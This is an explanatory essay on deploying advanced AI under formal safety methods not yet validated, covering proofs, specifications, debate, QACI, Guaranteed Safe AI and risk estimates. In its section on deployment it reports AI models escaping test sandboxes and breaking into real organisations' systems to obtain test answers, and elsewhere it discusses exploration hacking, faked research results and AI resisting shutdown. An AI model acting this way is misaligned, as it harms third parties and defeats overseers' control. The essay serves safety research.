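# Whether to deploy an advanced AI system with a formal safety method that is not yet validated

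## What is a formal safety method, and when does it count as validated?

A formal safety method is a way of making an AI system safe that relies on a mathematical claim someone could in principle prove. Researchers have proposed several. Some involve giving a system a goal written in mathematics, others involve proving a property of the procedure that trains it, and others involve proving how it behaves inside a mathematical description of its surroundings. The researchers are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Each proposal has some chance of working, but nobody has shown that any of them works for a system that capable. A developer who thought such a method promising would have to decide whether to rely on it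 and deploy a powerful system or wait for better evidence.

Developers usually train an AI system by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well, then test it for bad behaviour and correct what they find. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains why this does not guarantee good behaviour. Testers can miss a serious fault. Evaluators spent months on ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also carry over to real use only where real inputs resemble the test inputs, and that assumption fails if a system can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

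Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods with three components. A specification is a mathematical statement of safe or desired behaviour. A world model is a mathematical description of the system's environment. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or a proved limit on the probability that it fails to. The result is a guarantee that the system behaves in a certain way if certain assumptions hold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also includes approaches that guarantee only a probability of meeting the specification.

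A guarantee covers cases that nobody has tried. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a robot that must avoid obstacles. A tester might run the control program with a top speed of 2 metres per second in a handful of rooms, while a prover treats the top speed as a symbol and establishes the result for every value. Testing can reveal faults but cannot rule them out, as a proof can for a model of the robot. The proof cannot show that the model is realistic.

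### Four points that need separate evidence

In an invented example, engineers want a warehouse delivery robot never to enter a marked floor zone while a person is in it. The robot stops at each zone's border, checks the latest sensor reading, and crosses only if the reading shows nobody inside the zone or within 0.16 metres of its edge. The engineers prove that the robot never enters an occupied zone, provided that its sensors report within 0.1 seconds and nobody moves faster than 1.6 metres per second, the default walking speed in the robot-safety formula that *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out. Their proof is that a person covers at most 1.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 metres in 0.1 seconds, so anyone outside the margin when the sensor took its reading is still outside the zone when the robot crosses.

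**The proof must be correct.** Suppose the engineers don't want the robot to wait for people who have just left, so they let it ignore the margin for anyone walking away from the zone. Their proof assumes that such a person will not come back. But somebody five centimetres past the border can turn round and be back inside within 0.1 seconds, just as the robot crosses. The theorem is therefore false, even though the specification is what everyone wanted, the sensors are on time, nobody walks too fast, and the robot runs exactly the program in the proof.

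This is the easiest of the four failures to prevent, because software such as Lean can check every step of a proof mechanically and would expose the missing case. But Lean only checks the proof against the problem statement, so a person must confirm that the statement describes reality correctly, as *AutoAssumption* (2026) notes of machine-discovered algorithms.

**The specification must express what people want.** Even a sound proof does not protect against hazards that the specification omits. If the specification only forbids the robot to enter an occupied zone, the robot can drive into a person who walks into a zone where it is already working, and the guarantee remains true. Mitsch and colleagues found a similar problem with passive safety, which requires that a robot never be moving when a collision occurs. A robot can satisfy this property by stopping where an oncoming vehicle has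 no room left to brake, so they also proved a stronger property that requires the robot to leave others room to manoeuvre.

Small, stable requirements such as speed limits and fenced areas are easier to write down than the intent behind a new instruction, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act physically. Machines can translate plain language into formal requirements, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that these translations usually follow the grammar of the formal language but often get the meaning wrong, which risks false assurance. Requirements for a general-purpose system are much harder to write down. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

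**The assumptions must hold in the world.** Suppose the warehouse's wireless network is congested every afternoon and readings arrive half a second late. A person can move 0.8 metres in that time, but the margin is only 0.16 metres, so the robot may enter an occupied zone even though the proof, the specification and the program are all correct. The same can happen if someone runs. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) describes the same dependence in robots that run on large learned models, where proved safety limits are only as reliable as the robot's estimate of its own situation.

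**The built system must match the one in the proof.** Finally, suppose the sensors respond promptly and the staff don't hurry, but the installed program stores distances in tenths of a metre and cuts 0.16 down to 0.1. The program now treats a person 0.11 metres from the zone as clear of it, and that person can be inside when the robot crosses. Engineers can watch for some mismatches while a machine runs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes *ModelPlex*, a technique that uses the verified model to derive a monitor, which checks whether the real machine's behaviour still fits that model.

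Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) classify these problems slightly differently in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. They call the distance between specification and intention the requirement gap, and group mismatched assumptions with much of the mismatch between program and machine as a single model gap. They argue that a sound proof closes neither gap. People can close both in a bounded case such as an 8-bit adder, which must output the sum of two numbers, because there are finitely many pairs of inputs and engineers can state everything relevant exactly. Even then, the result covers only the arithmetic, not heat, timing or power. In an open and changing world, nobody can certify that a model omits nothing important, because the certificate would rest on another model.

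A formal safety method counts as validated when the evidence on the proof, the specification, the assumptions and the built system is strong enough, though short of certainty, for others to rely on the safety claim for a stated use. Evidence gathered in a warehouse of walking adults, for example, would not cover a school corridor. The evidence can also go out of date, because networks, software and people's habits change. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to sceptics that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is an advantage because an engineer who has written down an assumption such as "0.1 seconds" knows what to measure.

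### Belief and validation

A researcher who has spent years on a method can express their confidence that it works as a probability. One researcher might say 60% and another 99%. Both may be reporting their confidence accurately, but neither figure gives a third party a reason to share it. The confidence may come from long familiarity or from arguments that nobody else has checked, and there is no record of past predictions about superintelligent systems to judge it against.

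To justify relying on a method, other people need evidence they can examine for themselves. For the robot, this would include a proof file that anyone can rerun, a specification that the warehouse staff have read and tried to break, weeks of sensor logs taken at the busiest hours, and a comparison of the installed program with the one in the proof. If the 99% rests on evidence of that kind, a stranger could reach a similar figure without trusting the researcher. Krentsel and colleagues call this assurance, which they define as justified confidence. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) applies the same distinction to the whole world, contrasting a world with AGI that merely turns out to be safe with one in which humanity has very good grounds for expecting safety. The distinction also matters for the researcher who says 60%, because an unvalidated method may still be sound,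 and a lack of evidence for it is different from evidence against it.

The higher figure is demanding. If the four points were independent, a researcher who was 88% sure of each would be about 60% sure of all four. To be 99% sure of all four, the researcher would need to be about 99.75% sure of each. The guarantee also weakens with repetition. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps stays safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the robot makes 1,000 crossings a day, the formula guarantees only about a 69% chance of a year in which no crossing breaks the specification.

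### What counts as deployment

Deployment here means letting a system act where its failure could do serious harm. This can happen inside the company that built it, even during training or testing. According to Krentsel and colleagues, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke out of its closed environment through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was trying to get the answers to the test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs of its Claude models, none of which involved a customer, and found three in which a model had entered the systems of real organisations, although its instructions stated that it had no internet access.

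The next level of exposure is internal use, in which a company's staff use the system to work on the company's code, security or next model. Limited release goes further and takes several forms. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) lists constrained environments, access for trusted users only, and releasing tools that an AI has developed instead of releasing the AI itself. Krentsel and colleagues describe the stages common in software engineering, in which developers run the program on recorded data, run it beside the live system without letting it affect anyone, give it to a small group, and then widen the group step by step. At each of these stages the developer can still withdraw the system and learn from what went wrong.

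After an irreversible launch, humans could no longer correct the system, for example because it could prevent them from switching it off. By contrast, anyone who sees the warehouse robot enter an occupied zone can cut the power, and the engineers can widen the margin the next day.

### Whether the first critical attempt allows a second

*AGI Ruin* (2022) is a widely cited source for the claim that such a launch allows no learning from failure. It was written by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. It is about alignment, the task of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. Yudkowsky accepts that people might manage this with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he argues that they must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time that failure would kill everyone.

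Yudkowsky (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. It runs roughly as follows. People can survive experiments only on systems too weak to kill them. A system strong enough to kill them differs from the weak ones in many ways, including that it can correctly judge that it would succeed in killing them. A safety method therefore has to carry over from the weak systems to the strong one, and no survivable experiment can confirm that it does. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars, which is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion.

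Planning to correct mistakes afterwards does not remove the problem, because the means of correction can fail too. NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars could receive software updates by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, and engineers never regained contact.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, narrows the claim in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). Any act is a critical attempt with respect to some assumption. Drinking bottled water, for example, is one with respect to the assumption that the water isn't poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. The lack of a second chance matters only when failure is reasonably likely. Carlsmith ties the critical moment to the first time AI could disempower humanity if it tried, whether as one system, as several acting together, or as many seeking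 power separately at about the same time. People may be able to prevent the single-system case by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one AI. The cases with multiple systems are harder to avoid, because the most likely defence against one powerful AI is other powerful AIs.

The contrary view is that failures will come early and small. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment, and now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, each of which teaches developers how to make the next one safe. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* similarly bets that even if nobody solves alignment, developers can build enough safeguards to catch a misaligned model and fix it. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, readers quote two alignment researchers who give reasons for hope. Paul Christiano expects trial and error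 on weaker systems to teach a great deal, and Sam Marks points out that systems may attempt deception before they are good at it. MIRI replied to OpenAI that the company's plan rests on unproven assumptions, and that the company should take responsibility for proving them.

The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn something from earlier systems, but not enough, and several commenters conclude that the dispute is about how much of what they learn carries over to later systems. The breaches of July 2026 fit the optimists' account in one respect, since people noticed them, survived them and could trace their causes. They are weaker evidence about the case pessimists fear, in which a system hides its failures until nobody can stop it.

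The forum post *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* argues that a formal method avoids the need for retries on a dangerous system, because researchers can attempt a provable method many times before anyone builds that system. It compares this to engineers with adequate blueprints, who need not build the same bridge a hundred times. The history of bridges only partly supports the comparison. By Dalrymple and colleagues' figures, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, though better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. Tegmark and Omohundro regard proof as the only route to controllable AGI, because even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible. Yudkowsky holds that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe, even in principle.

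Part of this disagreement depends on which of the four points is meant. If a theorem covers systems of every level of ability, its proof applies to a superintelligence as much as to a toy system, and people can check it before launch. But measurements of whether the theorem's assumptions hold come from the weaker systems that people have been able to study, so Yudkowsky's objection fully applies to those measurements.

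## Which formal methods exist, and how far has each been validated?

The main proposals differ in what they are meant to prove, so each leaves different matters to measurement. QACI, from a small non-profit, uses mathematics only to state what an AI should aim for. Debate is a training procedure, and its best-known theorem concerns an idealised version. Guaranteed Safe AI, the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, calls for a separate proof about each system in a model of its surroundings. For a system anywhere near AGI, none of these proposals yet has adequate evidence covering all of the proof, the specification, the assumptions and the built system.

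### QACI, a goal written in mathematics

QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Tamsin Leake devised the scheme and founded Orthogonal, a European non-profit, to pursue it. In the group's founding announcement, *Orthogonal*, Leake called QACI the foremost agenda. Orthogonal divides alignment into two jobs: writing a formal goal that would lead to a good world if pursued, and designing an AI that takes a formal goal as input and pursues it. QACI is the group's best candidate for the first job and leaves the second open.

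Orthogonal wants to state an AI's goal in mathematics because an AI interprets words through its own concepts, which may shift as it learns or rewrites itself. A formal goal is good if a reasoner with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions when given that goal. Engineers would then need an AI capable enough to approximate that reasoner.

The AI receives an expression that gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1. It has to output a single action with as high a score as it can find, and then it stops. In outline, the score of an action a is

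Score(a) = Σₕ Prior(h) × Match(h) × Good(a, h)

Each h is a hypothesis about which universe the AI is in and where in that universe it is. Prior(h) is larger for simpler hypotheses, Match(h) measures how well h fits the data the AI's builders supply, and Good(a, h) is how good action a would be if h were true. Nobody could evaluate this sum, because it ranges over every universe a computer could simulate. The AI would have to estimate it, much as people guess what a friend will order in a restaurant without simulating the friend's brain.

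The difficult term is Good(a, h). Leake does not try to define goodness, and instead makes the expression refer to what a particular person would answer after long thought:

1. Before the launch, the person generates a large random file and reads it at once. In reality it holds only noise. Had it held a question, the person would have worked on the question for a fixed time, perhaps a week, and saved an answer.
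2. The expression picks out that file within a mathematical model of the universe.
3. The expression swaps the noise for a question of the same length, such as a request for a good scoring of actions.
4. The model runs forward from the swap until the person's answer appears.
5. The answer, read as a piece of mathematics, supplies Good(a, h).

A week is short for deciding what is good, so the person can return an answer that contains a further question, with notes, for another run of the same week. A large network of such weeks would also protect the result against one bad week, for example one in which the person has an accident. The AI has no chance to flatter, threaten or deceive the person, because the whole interval lies before its launch.

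Most of the mathematics is in step 2. A model of the universe has no labels marking some bits as a file on somebody's laptop, so Leake and Julia Persson, a colleague at Orthogonal, define a location as a pair of programs. The first, f, splits a state of the world into the file and everything else. The second, g, builds a state of the world from a file and that remainder. In a toy world of eight bits, 01101011, where the file is the last four, f returns the file 1011 and the remainder 0110. Given the file 0000 and the same remainder, g builds the altered world 01100000. A pair qualifies only if f recovers the inserted file from any altered world that g builds.

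Many absurd pairs pass this test, including one whose g builds a quite different planet around the new file. Leake and Persson therefore give more weight to pairs with simple, fast programs and to pairs whose altered worlds share most of their past with the real one.

Forgery is a harder problem, because in some of the futures that the expression covers, another powerful AI could fill its universe with fake answers, and the expression might return one of those before the person's. Leake and Persson offer two defences. First, for each pair of programs, the expression uses only the matching states that are closest in time. Second, the person's answer carries a signature from a function that people can compute outside the AI, but that must require too much computation for the AI to evaluate by any method. They suggest a function that needs a quantum computer, with the AI confined to an ordinary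 one. This defence assumes a limit on what a superintelligence can do, and experiments on weaker systems would reveal little about whether that limit holds. They also say they chose the signature's length because it felt sufficient.

So far the work consists of definitions, some of them provisional. For example, Leake and Persson had not settled whether to combine the scoring functions from different hypotheses by averaging or by a bargaining rule that would make it harder for some of them to threaten others. They do not prove that a high score means a good outcome. Orthogonal does not expect the plan to save more than half of possible futures, and perhaps not more than a tenth, but it believes that most of the futures that survive will do so because of this plan.

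*The formal goal is a pointer*, a 2024 essay, responds to a common first objection to QACI, that nobody can compute the expression. It argues that the goal does not need to contain human values and only has to pick them out, as the phrase "the contents of this box" picks out something the speaker has never seen. A superintelligence would have a good model of human values anyway, and could work out what the expression refers to without running the simulation. That answers the objection, but it makes the method depend entirely on the accuracy of the pointer. The essay accepts that if the pointer picks out the wrong thing, the AI will notice the mistake and maximise the wrong thing anyway.

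The longest exchange below the essay concerns moral uncertainty (not knowing which moral view is right). One commenter asked about Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud. If they had bad values, QACI needs a way to choose a person with good ones. If they had good values but judged badly, an AI could make a similar mistake before it is clever enough to understand its goal. The author was 60% confident that nearly everyone would converge on the same values if they were rational enough, and also 60% confident that an AI would be less prone to such errors than a powerful human. About the second claim, the author added, "I would not want to stake the fate of the universe on this claim."

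The commenter was not persuaded, and would not trust even their own values in this role, because a person given control of the universe may come to want different things than they do in ordinary life. They would rather point the AI at a social process that most people could justifiably trust. They also noted that some moral theories are incompatible with maximising expected value, so a goal of that form settles a philosophical dispute in advance. The author thought those theories were almost certainly wrong. These disagreements are about the specification, and more mathematics about files and signatures would not resolve them.

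### Debate, and what its theorems leave out

Debate is a way of training an AI on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two copies of a system argue over an answer, a person decides which argued better, and training rewards the winner. The method assumes that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one against an equally able opponent. If so, arguing honestly is the best strategy, and training should teach it.

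Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) recall the central theorem in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly, and can cross-examine each other. Under these assumptions, a judge whose computing effort grows only moderately with the length of the question can get the right answer to any question in a class called NEXP. A "yes" answer to one of these questions has a proof, but the proof may be exponentially long. A question 100 symbols long might need a proof with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is too long for anyone to read.

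The judge can manage with so little because the debaters explore a single path. One debater breaks the answer into subclaims, the other disputes one of them, and the first breaks that one down in turn, until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge. Good debaters foresee where each line of argument leads and steer towards the weak point. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, although it follows only one of countless possible sequences.

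Real debaters have limited computing power, which leads to the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, one of them false, so that neither side can find the false one. The honest debater may know that the argument has a flaw, but under the older rules it cannot win without pointing to the flaw, so the dishonest debater is not penalized.

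*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes new debate rules meant to fix this. A prover, Alice, breaks the question into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, only has to give each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and argues that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, exactly one is false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob can give every step 99%. Alice cannot show that 99% is wrong for any step, so the hidden flaw no longer helps her.

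The new rules work well only on stable questions, where small changes in the probabilities do not change the overall verdict. Long chains of reasoning can easily be unstable. A chain of 100 independent steps holds with a probability of about 37% if each step has a probability of 99%, and about 61% if each has a probability of 99.5%, so half a percentage point per step can turn a probable "no" into a probable "yes". On an unstable question the procedure returns no answer, which is safe but useless, and nobody yet knows how many of the important questions are unstable.

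Most experiments with debate have used simple rules and a set of questions about written passages. Debate improved the judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, such as access to the text. It has not done so when judges and debaters had roughly the same information. That setting is closer to the intended use, where the AI's advantage over its judge would be greater ability rather than access to a document.

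### The safety case for a debate-trained researcher

Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked what a company would have to show before it could rely on debate. They answered with a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In their scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research, and the danger is that the system sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. One copy only answers questions and cannot run code. The other works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and does what would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre.

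The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best play. A proof could establish that efficient debaters of this kind exist, and a levelling-off in rewards would indicate that training has settled. Neither would show that it has settled in the right place. A system might avoid trying certain strong arguments so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out and call it a major gap.
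2. Debaters near their best play are wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. Here the comparison is with an imaginary exhaustive debate, in which judges rule on every branch of the argument. Buhl and colleagues suppose that such a debate would reach the truth, but list ways in which it might not. Judges may share a bias, some truths may come only from experience that nobody can lay out as an argument, and a debater may use one word in two senses in different branches.
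3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher level, ε, once the system is in use. The company would keep holding debates about the system's answers and actions, and would retrain it every k steps.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to a disaster.

The fourth claim confines the method to low-stakes use, in which no small number of decisions can do great harm. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost and T the number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues state that the system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, is then at most on the order of

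ρk√T + ρε′T

The first term is the loss from mistakes made before retraining catches them. It grows more slowly than T, so its average per decision shrinks over time. The second term comes from errors that debate cannot detect, and its average does not shrink. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a system that takes 10,000 actions would make about ten bad ones. Ten are tolerable if sabotage takes a hundred coordinated bad actions, but if a single action could let the system escape, ρ is enormous and the bound gives no useful assurance.

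The third claim also fails in high-stakes use, because retraining after a fatal mistake does not help. Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be low-stakes. They hope that early AGI would be low-stakes under careful conditions, and that it could do alignment research that makes later systems safer. Even for low-stakes use, they judge that current techniques do not support a strong argument. Unusually, their diagrams leave evidence boxes blank where they have no evidence, including the box for stability, so readers can see which parts of the argument are unsupported.

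### Guaranteed Safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

There are at least two ways to use the kind of proof that Dalrymple and colleagues call for. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a process for getting highly trusted outputs, such as code, from an AI that nobody fully trusts. It also lists a "gatekeeper", a system that stands between people and a dangerous AI and allows only the actions it can prove safe. The gatekeeper is more ambitious because its world model has to cover whatever the AI's actions might affect.

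For a physical system such as a power grid, the work would run roughly as follows. Engineers and AI agents write a model of how the grid behaves and agree on a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the controller did nothing. An AI then designs a controller and produces a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies that the controller meets the specification. A small, trusted program checks the certificate. While the grid runs, a monitor checks for signs that the model no longer fits, and a backup controller can take over if needed.

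Certificates are useful because they are much easier to check than to find. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls as a system runs. For a ball rolling in a bowl, that quantity is energy. Friction keeps lowering it, so we know the ball must come to rest at the bottom without tracing every possible path. Finding a Lyapunov function by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network would be hopeless, but an AI may be able to learn one, and people would need to trust only the checker.

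ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds the development of such tools through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The programme had planned to support a team that would build specialised AI systems to use the tools, but it cancelled the selection in November 2025, shortly before the application deadline. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive without its work. He also thought the programme would probably not have chosen any team.

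The current director, Nora Ammann, set out the revised plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into the mathematical tools. The original plan also aimed to help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers, by demonstrating useful AI under mathematical guarantees. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme has turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

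This is much less ambitious than the original plan, though not because anyone found an error in the mathematics. The programme ends in late 2027 and may well produce verified software that withstands attack. A firewall has a narrow job that people can describe precisely, so success would be good evidence about AI-written proofs and about the match between a proof and a program, but weak evidence that anyone can write a specification and a world model for a general-purpose system.

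Much of the remaining work concerns questions that a proof checker cannot settle. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions. The programme funds tools that help people audit these by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden premises. It also supports work on how a regulator could be sure that a proof applies to the system under review. A small checker is supposed to make it unnecessary to trust the AI that wrote the proof, but Ammann notes that how much AI agents can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The programme is still considering whether to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

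### Scientist AI, the learning-theoretic agenda and heuristic arguments

Three other research programmes aim to develop formal methods but have produced fewer results. In Scientist AI, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a powerful system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. It would be Bayesian, meaning that it would consider many theories and weight each by its plausibility and its fit with the data. It could do science and also check the actions that a less trustworthy AI proposes. For example, if a theory with 90% of the weight implies that an action is harmless and a theory with the other 10% implies a 50% chance of disaster, the system would report a 5% risk. A rule that blocks any action with a risk above 1% would then stop it, even though the favoured theory implies no danger.

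That protection depends on the system considering at least one theory close to the truth, on training that produces something near the ideal Bayesian calculation, and on a definition of harm. In 2025, Arb Research estimated that the programme had between one and ten full-time researchers. The estimate is rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda begins with more basic theory. It aims to develop a mathematical account of learning agents that is good enough to prove limits on how far such an agent will fall short of what its user wants. In PreDCA, one design from the agenda, the AI searches its model of the universe for whoever created it and then helps them. Leake took the idea of relying on a person as they were before the AI's launch from PreDCA. ALTER (2025), an Israeli non-profit that had worked with Kosoy's team, reported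 that the team had become a separate organisation with new funding, and that one of the team's researchers had presented a paper at COLT, the main conference on learning theory.

Heuristic arguments, also called heuristic explanations, are meant to address rare failures. If a network behaves catastrophically on one input in a billion, testing a million random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center want to calculate such probabilities from the network's internal structure. Arb Research describes their target as predictions that are certifiably at least as accurate as random sampling and, in most cases, need less computation. Part of the programme depends on an unproved conjecture that, roughly, when a computation has a striking property that random computations lack, there is a short explanation that an algorithm can check. Arb Research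 also lists an essay on the obstacles the agenda faces.

All three programmes were still open research in June 2026, judging by the founding announcement of Resolution, a non-profit that hopes to combine several of them. The announcement listed Scientist AI beside debate among the methods Resolution wants to study, and described heuristic arguments as a source of conjectures in complexity theory that people from other fields might settle. On learning theory, it noted that researchers had proved safety guarantees in the limit of enough training for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but not for neural networks or any other learner powerful enough to plausibly reach AGI. Kosoy's programme has the same gap.

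### Resolution and the case for many bets

Resolution's founders have worked on these methods for years. Geoffrey Irving, its scientific head, co-invented debate and was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how structure forms in neural networks during training. In their announcement, they assume that superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that AI companies' current work is unlikely to give confidence in advance that it will go well. They write that they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, whether based on a better scientific understanding of neural networks or on theorems about training.

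They respond by pursuing many approaches at once, all of which could fail. They hope to raise $100–150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, with AI systems doing much of the research. If five methods each had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 41%. But the chances are probably not independent, since several of the methods assume that neural network training will find the solution the theory describes, and those methods would all fail if it does not. A developer would also need to know which of the five had worked.

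The founders plan to prove that certain training procedures are safe under stated assumptions about training, not to prove guarantees for neural networks. They then plan to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can, accepting that the assumptions may never hold exactly. They write that debate would be useless if the safe outcome existed in theory but practical training could not reach it. Because their proofs will concern simplified models, they expect that further experiments could always add to the confidence a proof provides.

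Part of their optimism comes from AI's recent progress in mathematics, which makes proofs much easier to obtain. This helps most with the first column of the table below and less with the other three, which require decisions about what people want and observations of real systems.

| Method | Proof | Specification | Assumptions | Built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QACI | Definitions only; no theorem links a high score to a good outcome | Largely written down; critics dispute whose values it would pick out | The AI cannot forge signatures and the person answers wisely; both untested | No AI that pursues a formal goal |
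| Debate | Theorems for idealised debaters; weaker results for realistic ones | Correct answers, as human judges assess them | Near-best play, stable questions and unbiased judges; all uncertain | Small experiments with simple rules |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Established for some software and control systems; none for AGI | Feasible for narrow tasks, unsolved for general ones | The world model must fit reality; monitors can catch some mismatches | Verified components; no gatekeeper for AGI |
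| Scientist AI | No guarantee for a trained system | Needs a definition of harm | A theory close to the truth is among those considered | Early research |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Theorems about simplified learners | A theory of users' goals, still in development | Real systems learn as the theory describes | None |
| Heuristic arguments | Open conjectures | Needs a formal description of the dangerous behaviour | The inputs studied resemble those in real use | No certified estimates for leading models |

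## What can a proof of safety show, and how do proved systems still fail?

A correct proof shifts people's uncertainty from how a system will behave in untested situations to whether the proof's assumptions hold and its specification captures what they want. For the warehouse robot, engineers can ask whether its sensors report on time instead of whether it will ever enter an occupied zone. This is usually progress, but how much depends on how likely the assumptions are to fail and what the system does when they fail.

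### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. They were studying safety reports on particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. A report of this kind gives the probability of disaster on the condition that its own argument is sound. Readers want to know the probability of disaster outright, which is

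P(fail) = P(fail | sound) × P(sound) + P(fail | unsound) × P(unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a company proves that its AI system will cause a disaster with a probability of at most one in a million, and outside experts think there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the argument. The first half of the formula comes to just under one in a million. The second half depends on how dangerous the system would be if the argument failed, and the proof provides no figure for that.

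| Chance of disaster if the argument is unsound | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1% | 101 in a million |
| 10% | about 1,000 in a million |
| 90% | about 9,000 in a million |

If the chance of disaster given a flaw is 10%, the overall risk is a thousand times the proved figure. Improving the bound from one in a million to one in a billion would reduce the overall risk by only about 0.1%, while cutting the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.1% would reduce it by about 90%. A proof that disaster is impossible sets the first term of the formula to zero but doesn't change the second, which is the risk from a flaw.

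The 1% is made up, but Ord and colleagues offer some rough guides. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers. By one statistical estimate, the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. If each of 30 steps has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. None of these figures comes from machine-checked mathematics, where errors in the steps themselves should be much rarer.

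The 30 steps come from a real case. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York ran a collider based partly on an analysis that put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even in a universe where such disasters were common, any observers would be on a planet that had survived, so Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected estimate was under one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless, but the collider had already been running for five years before anyone knew that.

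Some physicists thought the formula applied too widely. *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, in the magazine Reason, reported that Mangano, a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, objected that he could apply a one in 1,000 chance of error to everything. Ord answered that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence, not to those whose results people can put right later. Ord and colleagues add that nobody has more reason to expect disaster from an act such as dropping a pencil than from not doing it, so the two risks cancel out.

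Mangano's objection is strongest where there is no independent reason to expect disaster. A collider is probably harmless even if the safety argument for it fails. Many researchers think that a superintelligence without working safeguards would probably not be harmless, which would put it near the bottom of the table. So people who agree about the quality of a proof can still give risk estimates that differ by a factor of thousands, because they disagree about how the system would behave if the proof did not apply.

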